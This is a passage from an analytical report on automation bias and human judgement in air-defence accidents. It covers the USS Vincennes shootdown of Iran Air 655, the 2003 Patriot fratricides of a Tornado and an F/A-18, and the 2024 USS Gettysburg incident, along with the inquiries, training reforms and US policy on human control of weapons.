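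The two aircraft could not be told apart by direction, because the airliner was flying almost straight from the airfield towards the ship. By 06:50 it was about 13 nautical miles closer to the ship than the airfield was, so its replies would have arrived about 160 microseconds earlier than replies from the airfield. The equipment could measure that difference, but the four-digit code the operator read did not show it.

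An aircraft on the ground 47 nautical miles away would normally be below the radio horizon. That morning, however, a layer of air near the surface was bending radio waves along the sea, which greatly extended the ship's detection range. The inquiry suggested that the reply came from a C-130 transport, an F-4 or an F-14 on the ground, but could not establish which. A C-130 took off as the ship fired its missiles, so it was probably on the airfield at 06:50. It was sending code 11 in Mode 1, which an operator might have mistaken for 1100 in Mode 2.

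This explanation is plausible, but it is a reconstruction. The tapes showed which track the supervisor had selected, but not where the reply came from. General George Crist, who headed Central Command and reviewed the findings, wrote that the source could not be verified.

The Mode 2 code would have been strong evidence if it had come from the airliner's position, since Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2. The doubtful step was linking the code to the airliner, and the crew had some evidence against that link. The tactical information coordinator, who helped to maintain the air picture, challenged the aircraft again and received only a civil code. Aegis also received no Mode 2 reply when it interrogated the aircraft. An F-14 that answered half of all challenges would have had only a 1 in 16 chance of failing to answer four in a row.

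Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the anti-air warfare coordinator accepted the match despite the civil code because Iranian military aircraft were known to send both kinds of code. He also sought independent evidence by having a sailor look for the flight in the airline schedule, but the sailor missed it. The compartment was dark, the flight was late, and the two airports were in different time zones.

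### The reused track number

Vincennes first assigned the airliner track number 4474. The frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the Link 11 data network as track 4131. Vincennes's computer correctly matched both numbers to one aircraft, adopted 4131 and sent a signal to drop 4474 from the network. About three minutes later, the British warship HMS Manchester joined the network and assigned 4474 to a friendly strike aircraft more than 100 miles away, over the Gulf of Oman.

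Anyone on Vincennes who still thought of the airliner as 4474 could now have called up the wrong aircraft's height and speed. Some later analysts have suggested that this caused the reports of a descent. The timeline gives this idea limited support. An operator selected the new 4474 for five seconds at about 06:52, and its speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that crew members later gave for the airliner.

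But the timing makes this a poor explanation for the most important reports. The system dropped track number 4474 about 40 seconds after that operator looked at it, and Fogarty concluded that the altitudes reaching the captain were correct until about 06:53:45. The coordinator who then reported a descent remembered the number changing while the airliner was still more than 30 nautical miles away.

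Fogarty gave little weight to the reuse of track number 4131. He found that Link 11 had never used it for two aircraft at once, and concluded there had been no track crossover. That rules out one fault in the network, but it does not establish which number each person had in mind. The senior officers who reviewed the report did not mention the reused number.

### How a climb became a descent

The tactical information coordinator testified that he reported falling altitude at 11 nautical miles, possibly at 10, and again at 9. The last report came as the missiles were being launched, too late to affect the decision. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review of Fogarty's findings that only 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first such report and the decision to fire.

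Fogarty suggested that the coordinator had either swapped range and altitude on his read-out or called out ranges that others took for altitudes. The figures fit this explanation well. Crist described the reported descent as 1,000 feet per mile, the rate that a listener who took the ranges "eleven, ten, nine" for thousands of feet would infer. The coordinator also remembered the aircraft being at 10,000 feet when it was 10 miles away, though its true altitude was then almost 13,000 feet.

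A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist offered another explanation, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The coordinator was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and under stress he may have unconsciously changed the data to fit that belief. The two explanations are compatible, because a person who expects a dive is more likely to hear an unlabelled "ten" as an altitude.

Some of the error may also have come from faulty memory. Several crew members recalled an altitude of 7,800 feet around the time of launch or impact. In one supervisor's case, Fogarty traced the figure to the airliner's height 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the aircraft was falling towards the sea. The supervisor had apparently seen a real number but later remembered seeing it earlier than he had, much as the airline pilots in Mosier and colleagues' study remembered cues that had not been there. Crowe noted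 that three others supported the coordinator's account of a descent, but doubted that they had all reached it independently.

The display made the mistake harder to catch because the large screens did not show live altitude. To see a trend, an officer had to look down at a read-out and compare its number with an earlier one. Fogarty recommended putting altitude on the large screens, and Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. The Navy's later experimental display addressed the same problem with a plot of altitude against range.

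Poor design does not explain why nobody near the captain made the check. His air-warfare adviser had a read-out directly in front of him, and Crist thought a quick glance would have shown the climb. Instead, the adviser passed on what he heard. He testified, "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", referring to people he knew to be reliable.

### Why the crew expected an attack

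Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas the week before, and they had flown patrols every day since. On both 1 and 2 July, the patrol began at 07:00 GMT. Flight 655 took off 27 minutes late, 13 minutes before an F-14 patrol might have been expected.

Iranian fighters had also flown during a surface battle in April, and an Iraqi aircraft had attacked the frigate USS Stark by mistake in 1987. To the west, an Iranian P-3 patrol plane had turned towards Vincennes on a course that could have helped it guide an attacker, although its crew had answered a challenge and promised to stay clear. It was reasonable to suspect an attack in these circumstances, but that suspicion was not evidence of Flight 655's altitude.

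During the gun battle, the crew had little attention to spare for checking the aircraft's identity. One of the ship's two main guns jammed, and Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to keep the other pointed at the boats. Books and equipment fell from desks in the combat information centre. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on spoken reports about the aircraft.

The captain had also reorganised the watch. His best air-warfare officer sat beside him as adviser but also had to report to the task force by radio, which Fogarty thought reduced the officer's ability to judge the aircraft for himself. A less experienced officer became anti-air warfare coordinator. The tapes recorded him repeatedly pressing buttons in the wrong order and receiving the message "select weapon". Meanwhile, the missile operator asked more than 20 times for a radar to illuminate the target before the coordinator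 completed the authorisation.

The captain of Sides, which tracked the same aircraft, judged that it was no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and would not pass close to his ship. Two of his operators thought it was a civil flight. Unlike Vincennes, however, Sides was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for it. The comparison shows that the available evidence allowed a better judgement, but it cannot separate the effects of stress, workload and leadership aboard Vincennes.

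### How far the crew trusted the computer

If Rogers had deferred to Aegis, he would have seen the aircraft's correct code and that it was climbing steadily. Fogarty concluded that Rogers might not have fired if the system had been his only source of tactical information. The crew relied too little on the computer for altitude, because they preferred a colleague's spoken report to the number on the console.

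The over-trust explanation is more convincing for the mistake about the aircraft's identity. The supervisor seems to have wrongly trusted that the indicator was reading the aircraft he had selected, when its gate was still over the airfield. Fogarty recommended a setting to make the gate follow the selected track, and better training in the indicator's modes.

The supervisor's mistake then appeared on screen as the label "F-14" beside the aircraft's symbol. Officers who saw the label could not tell that it was based on a single reply that nobody had managed to repeat. Crist wrote that entering it in the system formed "a positive, authoritative identification". In that sense, the officers over-trusted an identity label that a person, not the automated system, had entered.

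The earlier label, "unknown, assumed enemy", came from a blanket rule that also covered Iranian airliners, so it gave almost no information about this aircraft. Crowe argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way without the F-14 report, because the aircraft would still have been a possible enemy. If he was right, the rule mattered more than the mistaken code. Crist ordered a correction to the guidance.

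### Disagreements over the findings

Crist and Crowe disagreed about the false reports of a descent. Crist thought the last one "may have been pivotal" and issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare adviser for failing to check it. Crowe thought it unlikely that this one report had determined the captain's decision, given the unanswered warnings and the short time left. He recommended withdrawing the letter, and the Secretary of Defense agreed. But Crowe also wrote that the adviser or the coordinator should confirm such reports, particularly just before the captain has to decide.

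No one can prove whether a correct report that the aircraft was climbing would have changed Rogers's decision to fire. He testified that altitude was one piece of information among many, but he said this after learning that he had killed 290 civilians. He held fire at 20 miles, which suggests that he was still weighing the evidence then and that a correct report could have mattered.

The press distinguished more sharply between human error and equipment failure. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported, from leaked findings, that the fault lay with sailors who had misread the radar data. Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, but his and Crowe's recommendations for the displays imply that the design could have helped the crew more. Crowe also noted that the Navy had never claimed Aegis could identify an aircraft's type.

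Responsibility for the unanswered warnings was also disputed. Crowe called the airliner's failure to monitor the distress frequency and reply "significantly negligent". According to Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Airbus A300B2-203 EP-IBU, Sunday 3 July 1988*, which summarises the ICAO investigation, the pilots could not receive the military distress frequency, and it is uncertain whether they would quickly have recognised that the warnings on the civil one were meant for them. Fogarty's findings support this doubt, because he thought the Navy's standard warnings did not make clear which aircraft they addressed.

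The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that Iran accused the United States of shooting the airliner down deliberately, and that Fogarty rejected this. He held that Iran shared responsibility for letting the airliner fly near a battle, and Crowe thought Iran bore most of the responsibility. The ICAO Council attributed the "accidental destruction" of the airliner to events and errors in identification (*Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization*, 1992). It did not blame Iran or adopt the finding of an international crime that Iran had asked for.

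The military was investigating its own conduct, and *USS Vincennes Shoots Down Iran Air Flight 655* (ADST, 2014), a collection of American diplomats' recollections, describes the US government at the time as being in "full damage-control mode". This is a reason to be cautious about the inquiry's judgements of blame. There is less reason to doubt its findings that the airliner was climbing and transmitting a civil code, because they embarrassed the Navy and testimony from USS Sides supported them.

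### What the investigators could not recover

The tapes recorded the radar data and many operators' button presses, but not what Rogers, his air-warfare adviser and the tactical action officer did at their consoles. The finding that the adviser never checked the altitude therefore rests on testimony. Fogarty's list of recorded circuits also omits the internal voice circuit that carried the reports of a descent, so nobody can replay the coordinator's words to check whether he said "range" or "altitude". The inquiry did not have the airliner's flight recorders, so it could not establish what the pilots had heard.

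Even complete recordings would have covered only one engagement, so they would not have shown whether the crew habitually trusted codes and labels too much. The task force counted its radio challenges in the month before the accident. Of 150, 125 went to Iranian military aircraft and only 2 to commercial flights. The count shows why crews had come to expect that an aircraft they challenged would be military, but not how often they had first misidentified it.

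## The inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. These accidents are a better test than the USS Vincennes case of whether operators trust automated classifications too much. In Iraq the classification was wrong and people acted on it, whereas the computer on Vincennes had held correct data about the airliner.

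Patriot's job in the 2003 Iraq war was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, about 60 Patriot fire units monitored airspace in which coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days. The Patriot units engaged nine ballistic missiles in that time.

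| | Tornado, 22 March | F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Automated classification | Anti-radiation missile | Ballistic missile |
| IFF result | No reply in Mode 4; Mode 1 codes not loaded | No public finding |
| Operating mode | Probably semi-automatic | Automatic against ballistic missiles, by the fullest account |
| Time to decide | About one minute | No public figure |
| Missing communications | The battery's own voice and data links to headquarters | No specific gap in the public findings |

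### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning at night to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at almost 18,000 feet, killing the pilot and navigator instantly.

The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track and received no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Ministry of Defence says the crew decided and launched, which fits semi-automatic operation, in which a person must authorise each shot, but it does not name the operating mode.

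The battery was working largely alone because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, which had proper voice and data links. The British board thought a view of the wider air picture would probably have helped the crew recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

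### How an aircraft met the criteria for a missile

Patriot's computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. A missile attacking a radar flies down towards it, and an aircraft landing at a nearby base may do the same. The Tornado was following the published speeds and heights for its return, yet it met the criteria as soon as it began to descend.

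In signal detection terms, these criteria set a low threshold. The British board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. If an enemy has no missiles of a certain type, every label of that type is wrong. The board also found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if the crew had waited.

A valid Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification as a missile and the engagement. Missiles carry no transponders, so the missing reply gave the crew no reason to doubt the classification. The missing reply had also contributed to that classification, so a crew who took it as confirmation would have counted the same evidence twice.

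The lack of a friend-or-foe reply was weaker evidence of a missile than it may have seemed. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly sorties to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If, to take an invented figure, 5 percent of friendly aircraft failed to reply, there would have been 200 silent friendly sorties for every missile. For a silent track to be as likely a missile as a friend, its flight profile would have had to be 200 times as probable for a missile as for a friendly aircraft. This is only a rough guide, because the ratio counts sorties and ballistic missiles across the whole war rather than what one battery saw.

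The real failure rate may have been higher than 5 percent. The Defense Science Board concluded that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had permanently fixed the problem.

### A transponder fault that nobody noticed

Ground crew had tested the Tornado's Mode 4 equipment before engine start and found it working, but the British board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any interrogation during the mission. An RAF missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft had reported no fault, but this does not prove that the unit received a valid reply.

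The most likely cause of the IFF failure was a loss of power supply. Some failures of this kind gave no warning in the cockpit, so the navigator could check that every switch was set correctly and still not know that the equipment was not working. Procedures existed for aircraft without a working IFF, but a crew had to know about the fault to use them. In this case, both the aircrew and the missile crew were relying on equipment that had failed.

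The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq, and the board counted this as a contributory factor. However, the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, and a power failure might have disabled both that mode and the encrypted one.

The American account put more weight on the aircraft than the British one did. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. The British board listed the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, communications or IFF procedures. The British list is more useful for prevention, because repairing one transponder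 would not have changed the criteria by which Patriot could classify another aircraft without a working transponder as a missile.

### The F/A-18

Eleven days later, two F/A-18s were flying back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk from central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's summary of the incident. A Patriot battery mistook one of the jets for an Iraqi missile and notified a command centre, which designated it a missile track. Seconds later, another battery nearer the front also reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending.

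The reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, before anyone corrected the mistake. The summary did not explain why a fighter looked like a much faster missile.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, led a review of both accidents. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he writes that the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist, and that investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference with the radar.

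He also gives a different account of the order. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told crews to keep their launchers in standby, which let the system stay in automatic mode without firing. When the false track appeared, the tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The director meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found no missile, and the interceptor homed in on the F/A-18.

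The two accounts imply different errors. If the centre ordered a launch, it acted on a wrong label, which is a commission error. If it ordered only readiness, the tactical director had forgotten, or never knew, what the equipment would do next. A prominent display of the operating mode might have prevented that mistake, but teaching him to doubt labels would not have. Hawley read inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew the system, so his account deserves weight, but he published this version 14 years later and does not reconcile it with Central Command's.

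On either account, the agreement between the batteries was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the two detections may not have been independent. One source of interference could have affected both radars, though the public findings do not establish whether it did.

They also do not show what IFF returned. If Hawley is right about the false track, even a working transponder might not have helped, because the system would have been following an empty point in the sky. Software that matched replies to tracks by position could then have attached the F/A-18's reply to a different track or to none.

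Blame was also disputed. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that investigators found violations of standard launch procedures. According to Hawley, an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director because it thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley considered that judgement a clear case of hindsight bias. Central Command announced that it would discipline nobody.

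### Hawley's diagnosis

Hawley had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted this mode from Safeguard, an American system designed to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, where there are many more aircraft and it is easier to confuse tracks. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, its guidance to crews was not to use automatic mode.

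The 1991 Gulf War changed that practice, because crews needed automatic mode to engage Iraqi Scud missiles in time. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no accidents. Hawley believes the apparent success made the Army complacent. He set out the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, but by his account he could not persuade the developers of the system and its training to be more cautious.

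In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked for a review of what he called "absolute trust in automation" among Patriot operators. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) describes the review, for which Hawley's team read the inquiry reports, interviewed specialists and observed crews in training. The team traced the accidents to decisions that designers, trainers and commanders had made over many years.

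Operational tests had repeatedly shown that Patriot could misclassify tracks. Developers did not fully correct the problem in later software, and crews' training and procedures did not include information about it. Instead, the organisation valued "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". The Army's board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key posts.

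The British board similarly found that crews learned to trust the system and had little practice recognising false alarms. The Defense Science Board also reported that the Army trained operators to trust the software. The agreement is notable, but the British and American investigators shared evidence, so their conclusions are not fully independent.

Hawley thinks that better training alone may not be enough, because fast automation is hard to supervise. Operators spend hours with little to do except watch, then have perhaps a minute to work out what is happening and decide whether to intervene. Laboratory studies have found that people monitor consistently reliable automation poorly when they have other tasks. Operators who seldom make engagement decisions also lose the skill they need on the rare occasions when the automation is wrong. Hawley thinks that an automated system with an inadequately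 trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the crew has formal authority over it.

Operators' trust could grow partly because losses were rare. Two in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, so a crew could go through the whole war without seeing a dangerous misclassification. But US crews made only 11 engagements, and two of those, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft. Seeing thousands of tracks handled correctly would have taught operators very little about how far to trust the system when it labelled a track as a missile.

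The case against the Army as an organisation is stronger than the case against individual operators. To show automation bias in Jovchevski and colleagues' strict sense, investigators would have to show that operators had usable evidence against the system's label. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a flight profile that matched the missile label, received no IFF reply, had about a minute to decide, and could not see the wider air picture. They might have asked whether a friendly aircraft was returning along a published route, but their training had not prepared them to look for a false alarm. Hawley's team also started from two known failures and had no count of the false missile labels that crews had rejected.

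### Retraining and its results

After the second accident, the Air Force, which controls when Patriot may fire, barred the batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

*Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which engineers also added to replace the practice of holding launchers in standby. With Weapon Safe on, an operator must explicitly approve each engagement, so an order to make launchers ready should no longer cause one to fire. This addresses the mistake in Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown, but an operator could still approve an engagement based on a wrong label.

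The Army changed its training to include incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators how to question the system's classifications. Hawley's team went further in a demonstration with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Expert operators taught the soldiers through deliberate practice, in which trainees work repeatedly on difficult cases and get feedback. Hawley calls the results positive but reports no scores or comparison group. The Army let units acquire the additional training equipment but did little to adopt the teaching method.

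Later tests offer some discouraging evidence about what the reforms achieved. J. Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from a Patriot user test that the system required expertise that "exceeds the current Army training standard". In 2017 Hawley reported that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gave no rate, so his report does not show whether they had become rarer. Training had not become much longer, and the Army still moved people out of Patriot crews before they could become proficient.

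### Patriot compared with Aegis

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a 2024 paper by Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares how the Army uses Patriot with how the Navy uses Aegis. Both systems can identify tracks, select threats and fire without human action, and both let operators do much of the work manually. The paper therefore attributes the difference in how much operators rely on automation mainly to the two services' policies and training.

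| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting the automation | Manual or automatic identification; semi-automatic or automatic engagement | Separate rules for sending IFF challenges, assigning identities, deleting false tracks, alerting operators and firing |
| Training | Criticised by the Army's inquiry for rote drills | Presented in a 1991 Navy manual as continuous, with warnings that IFF may malfunction |
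| Expected role of the operator | Under 2002 guidance, supervise a system that by default engages automatically | Several qualified sailors help to identify each track and can do so manually |

An Aegis crew can switch these rules on individually or together, and the rule for IFF challenges applies only within a chosen area. A crew could therefore automate the challenges and still assign every identity manually. Patriot's modes also separate identification from engagement, but Hawley describes its automatic engagement mode as mostly all or nothing. Once it is on, operators can do little to influence individual decisions. Kahn and colleagues treat the two systems as functionally very similar, which probably understates this difference.

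They conclude that the Army's choices favoured the machine, while the Navy's favoured the person. The Army's 2002 guidance fits this conclusion, since it made automatic engagement the default because ballistic missiles left very little time. However, automatic firing cannot explain all the accidents. Kahn and colleagues note that in some, a person working in semi-automatic mode had confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track. Requiring an operator's approval delays firing but adds little protection if the operator approves whatever the system recommends.

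The evidence about the Navy is weaker. The 1991 manual warns sailors that their IFF equipment may be faulty, as a cautious organisation would. But it also tells them that, when time is short and a contact has not replied correctly, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". Much the same inference from a missing reply contributed to the shootdown of the Tornado. The manual also appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so it cannot show what that ship's crew had learned.

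The Vincennes accident fits the broad claim that Aegis crews can rely too little on their computer. But Kahn and colleagues overstate what the system did when they write that Aegis identified the aircraft as civilian. It had received a civil code but never labelled the track as civilian.

The Navy's preference for human decisions also did not ensure that a person would stop a mistaken attack. When the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, the battle watch captain did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement, according to Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

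The missions differ too much to compare the two services by counting accidents. In Iraq, dozens of Patriot fire units spent a month defending against ballistic missiles under heavy friendly air traffic. Aegis ships have spent decades at sea, much of that time on patrols where nobody fired. To compare error rates, researchers would need to know how many ambiguous tracks each system handled and how often crews accepted or rejected its classification. Training and doctrine may plausibly have had an effect, but without those figures researchers cannot separate it from the effect of the mission.

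### Whether automation leaves operators a real decision

*Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, surveys 28 air-defence systems and several accidents, including the Patriot shootdowns and Iran Air Flight 655. Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have reduced operators from active controllers to supervisors with a small but nearly impossible task. To intervene sensibly, an operator must understand how the system reaches its result, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have time to think. In their view, operators often lack all three.

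The Tornado shootdown fits this description well. The Patriot crew had no reason to know how broad the missile criteria were, could not see the wider air picture, and had a minute to decide. The F/A-18 shootdown also fits if the tactical director did not know what his order would make the launchers do. The argument is weaker for Vincennes, where relying more on the computer might have helped. A survey that concentrates on accidents cannot show how often supervisors stop a wrong engagement, because those cases rarely become public.

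Bode and Watts also worry about precedent. If armed forces treat the operator's present role in air defence as acceptable human control, they may adopt the same low standard for new weapons. This policy argument does not depend on showing that automation caused every accident in the survey.

### The case for automation

Despite his criticisms, Hawley does not want to remove automatic engagement, because an enemy might launch so many ballistic missiles at once that people could not keep up. If ten missiles arrived within a minute and an operator needed 15 seconds to judge each one, the operator could deal with only four. A crew who insisted on approving every shot would then be guilty of disuse, and the missiles they had not reached might kill the people they were defending.

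Patriot's record against missiles in Iraq supports this argument. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the nine missiles caused damage or casualties. Requiring Air Force permission for every shot could have prevented these results, because there is often too little time to ask before a ballistic missile hits. Patriot units fired no more missiles in the war after that restriction took effect, and Hawley thinks it was lucky that no more ballistic missiles came.

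In Iraq, Patriot batteries had only nine engagements in 30 days, about one every three days, and friendly aircraft were in the air throughout. The Defense Science Board thought the largely automatic procedures would suit heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for those conditions. It recommended more operator control, along with repairs to Mode 4, better sharing of the air picture and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

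Using automatic mode for missiles and requiring human approval for aircraft would not have saved the Tornado or the F/A-18, because the system had classified both as missiles. The need for speed justifies automatic fire only if the missile label is reliable, and in 2003 that label failed. Narrower criteria for classifying targets as missiles and independent sensors would address the problem directly. When attacks are infrequent, crews can also use Weapon Safe to take a second look, and then switch it off if too many missiles arrive.

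### US rules on human judgement

The main American policy is the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* on lethal autonomous weapons, updated in January 2025, explains that "appropriate" is a flexible term and that the policy does not require a person to control the weapon manually. Judgement can also mean deciding beforehand where, when and how to use the weapon.

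The directive requires senior officials to approve some new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts certain human-supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or saturation attacks. The exemption suits the kind of defence that Patriot and Aegis provide, so a fully automatic engagement can comply with American policy.

Hawley is sceptical of such general requirements. Air-defence systems had been subject to a similar one, "positive human control", for about 20 years, but nobody had clearly defined it. In his experience it had little effect on design or operations, and people could claim to meet it by putting someone in front of the console. The directive's requirements for the interface are more concrete. Trained operators must be able to understand it, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on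 and off. A tactical director who could see that his batteries were in automatic mode would have been more likely to know that a "ready" order would cause them to fire.

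## The inquiry into USS Gettysburg and other recent misidentifications

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18F fighters returning to the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its two crew members ejected, and the second narrowly missed the other. The ship's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and the crew concluded that they were anti-ship cruise missiles. In Iraq, Patriot computers had labelled friendly aircraft as missiles, but nothing made public suggests that Gettysburg's Aegis system did so.

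Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who commanded a different carrier strike group, oversaw the Navy's 152-page investigation, according to Air Force Times. The Navy released it in December 2025 with reports on three other accidents from the same deployment. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* describes it as the most heavily redacted of the four. Journalists have quoted passages about the equipment and the decision to fire, but the Navy blacked out names, punishments and many of the conclusions.

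### The night of 21–22 December

As the strike group's air defence commander, Gettysburg was responsible for protecting the other ships from air attack. It had rejoined Truman only on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement in Yemen that had been attacking merchant ships and warships for about a year. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the crew had expected, and commanders switched some of the strike jets to defending the ships. Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the switch surprised him and that he had called his superiors to raise concerns.

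The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the jet Gettysburg shot down had been refuelling the defending fighters. As the aircraft headed back to the carrier, a new watch was taking over in the cruiser's combat information centre. The crew had to reduce the coverage of the ship's main radar, the SPY-1, because a helicopter was landing on board. The ship's IFF malfunctioned, and so did the radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the carrier's early-warning aircraft. Some radio messages went unacknowledged, and observers on Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

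The cruiser fired at 23:25 and 23:26 GMT. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the first jet's pilot saw the missile climb and assumed it was aimed at a Houthi drone, until it turned towards him. The second jet's crew saw the explosion and then a second missile heading towards them. They lit their afterburners, and the pilot kept a hand on the ejection handle. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind them and fell into the sea.

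Someone then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain, who could order a ceasefire on the strike group commander's behalf, did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. Both missiles were in the air within about a minute, so even a prompt order could have prevented only the second shot.

Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire at it. The main press accounts do not explain why. The reason might show what evidence was enough to make this crew stop.

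### Faults in the identification equipment

Several of the ship's watchstanders told investigators that the IFF had frequent, intermittent faults, and listed four kinds. The interpretations in the table are based on the usual meanings of the terms. "Video" here means the processed signal that the equipment draws on the screen.

| Fault reported | What the crew would probably see | Possible mistake |
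|---|---|---|
| Stale IFF video | An old reply that stays on the screen | Treating an object as a friend because of an outdated reply |
| Mode 5 video not displayed | No encrypted reply, even if the aircraft sent one | Treating a friend as silent |
| IFF not correlating with CEC | A reply that the system has not attached to the track shared between ships | Missing the friend label on the shared track |
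| IFF spiral tracks | False contacts in a spiral, perhaps from replies to other ships' challenges | Overlooking a real reply in the clutter |

Most of these faults could prevent the system from recognising a friendly aircraft even if the aircraft's transponder was working perfectly. Stale replies could instead make an enemy appear friendly, so the crew could not have compensated simply by assuming that the system's errors were always missed friends.

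Link 16 should have provided a second way to recognise the jets, because friendly aircraft use it to broadcast their position and identity in PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification) messages. Investigators found that Gettysburg's Link 16 performance had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks, with numerous outages in the days and hours before the shootdown. They also listed a problem with PPLI among the ship's deficiencies.

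Air Force Times reports one outage of the link that evening, from about six o'clock until just after nine. If all its times are in GMT, as those for the shots are, the link had been back for more than two hours when the ship fired, so that outage alone would not explain why the jets had no friend label. The end of the outage may have encouraged the crew to think that the link was working again.

The reduced radar coverage probably made things worse. A crew that has followed an aircraft since take-off has good reason to think it friendly even if its IFF replies stop. If the radar loses the aircraft and then detects it again, it may appear as a new track with no history, already close and heading towards the ships. A cruise missile flying low over the sea can look similar, because the radar cannot detect it until it comes over the horizon.

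The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the accident, although the same article describes the IFF and radar malfunctions. The remark may exclude only mechanical faults, not electronic or software ones. It does not show that the equipment was sound, because the investigators mentioned the deficient condition of the ship's IFF and its Link 16 problem in their conclusion about the captain's decision.

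### Why the watch team did not know

According to TWZ, the people on watch at the time of the shootdown did not know that the IFF was not working. This is compatible with watchstanders telling investigators that faults were frequent, because a crew may know that a fault comes and goes without knowing whether it is present at a given moment. Each period of normal operation also gives them a reason to think that the problem has gone away.

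A change of watch adds to the difficulty because the sailors going off duty have to pass on the air picture and also explain which parts are unreliable. If they mention only the tracks on the screen, their replacements may assume that a friendly aircraft would appear as friendly. Public accounts do not describe what the outgoing team told the incoming one.

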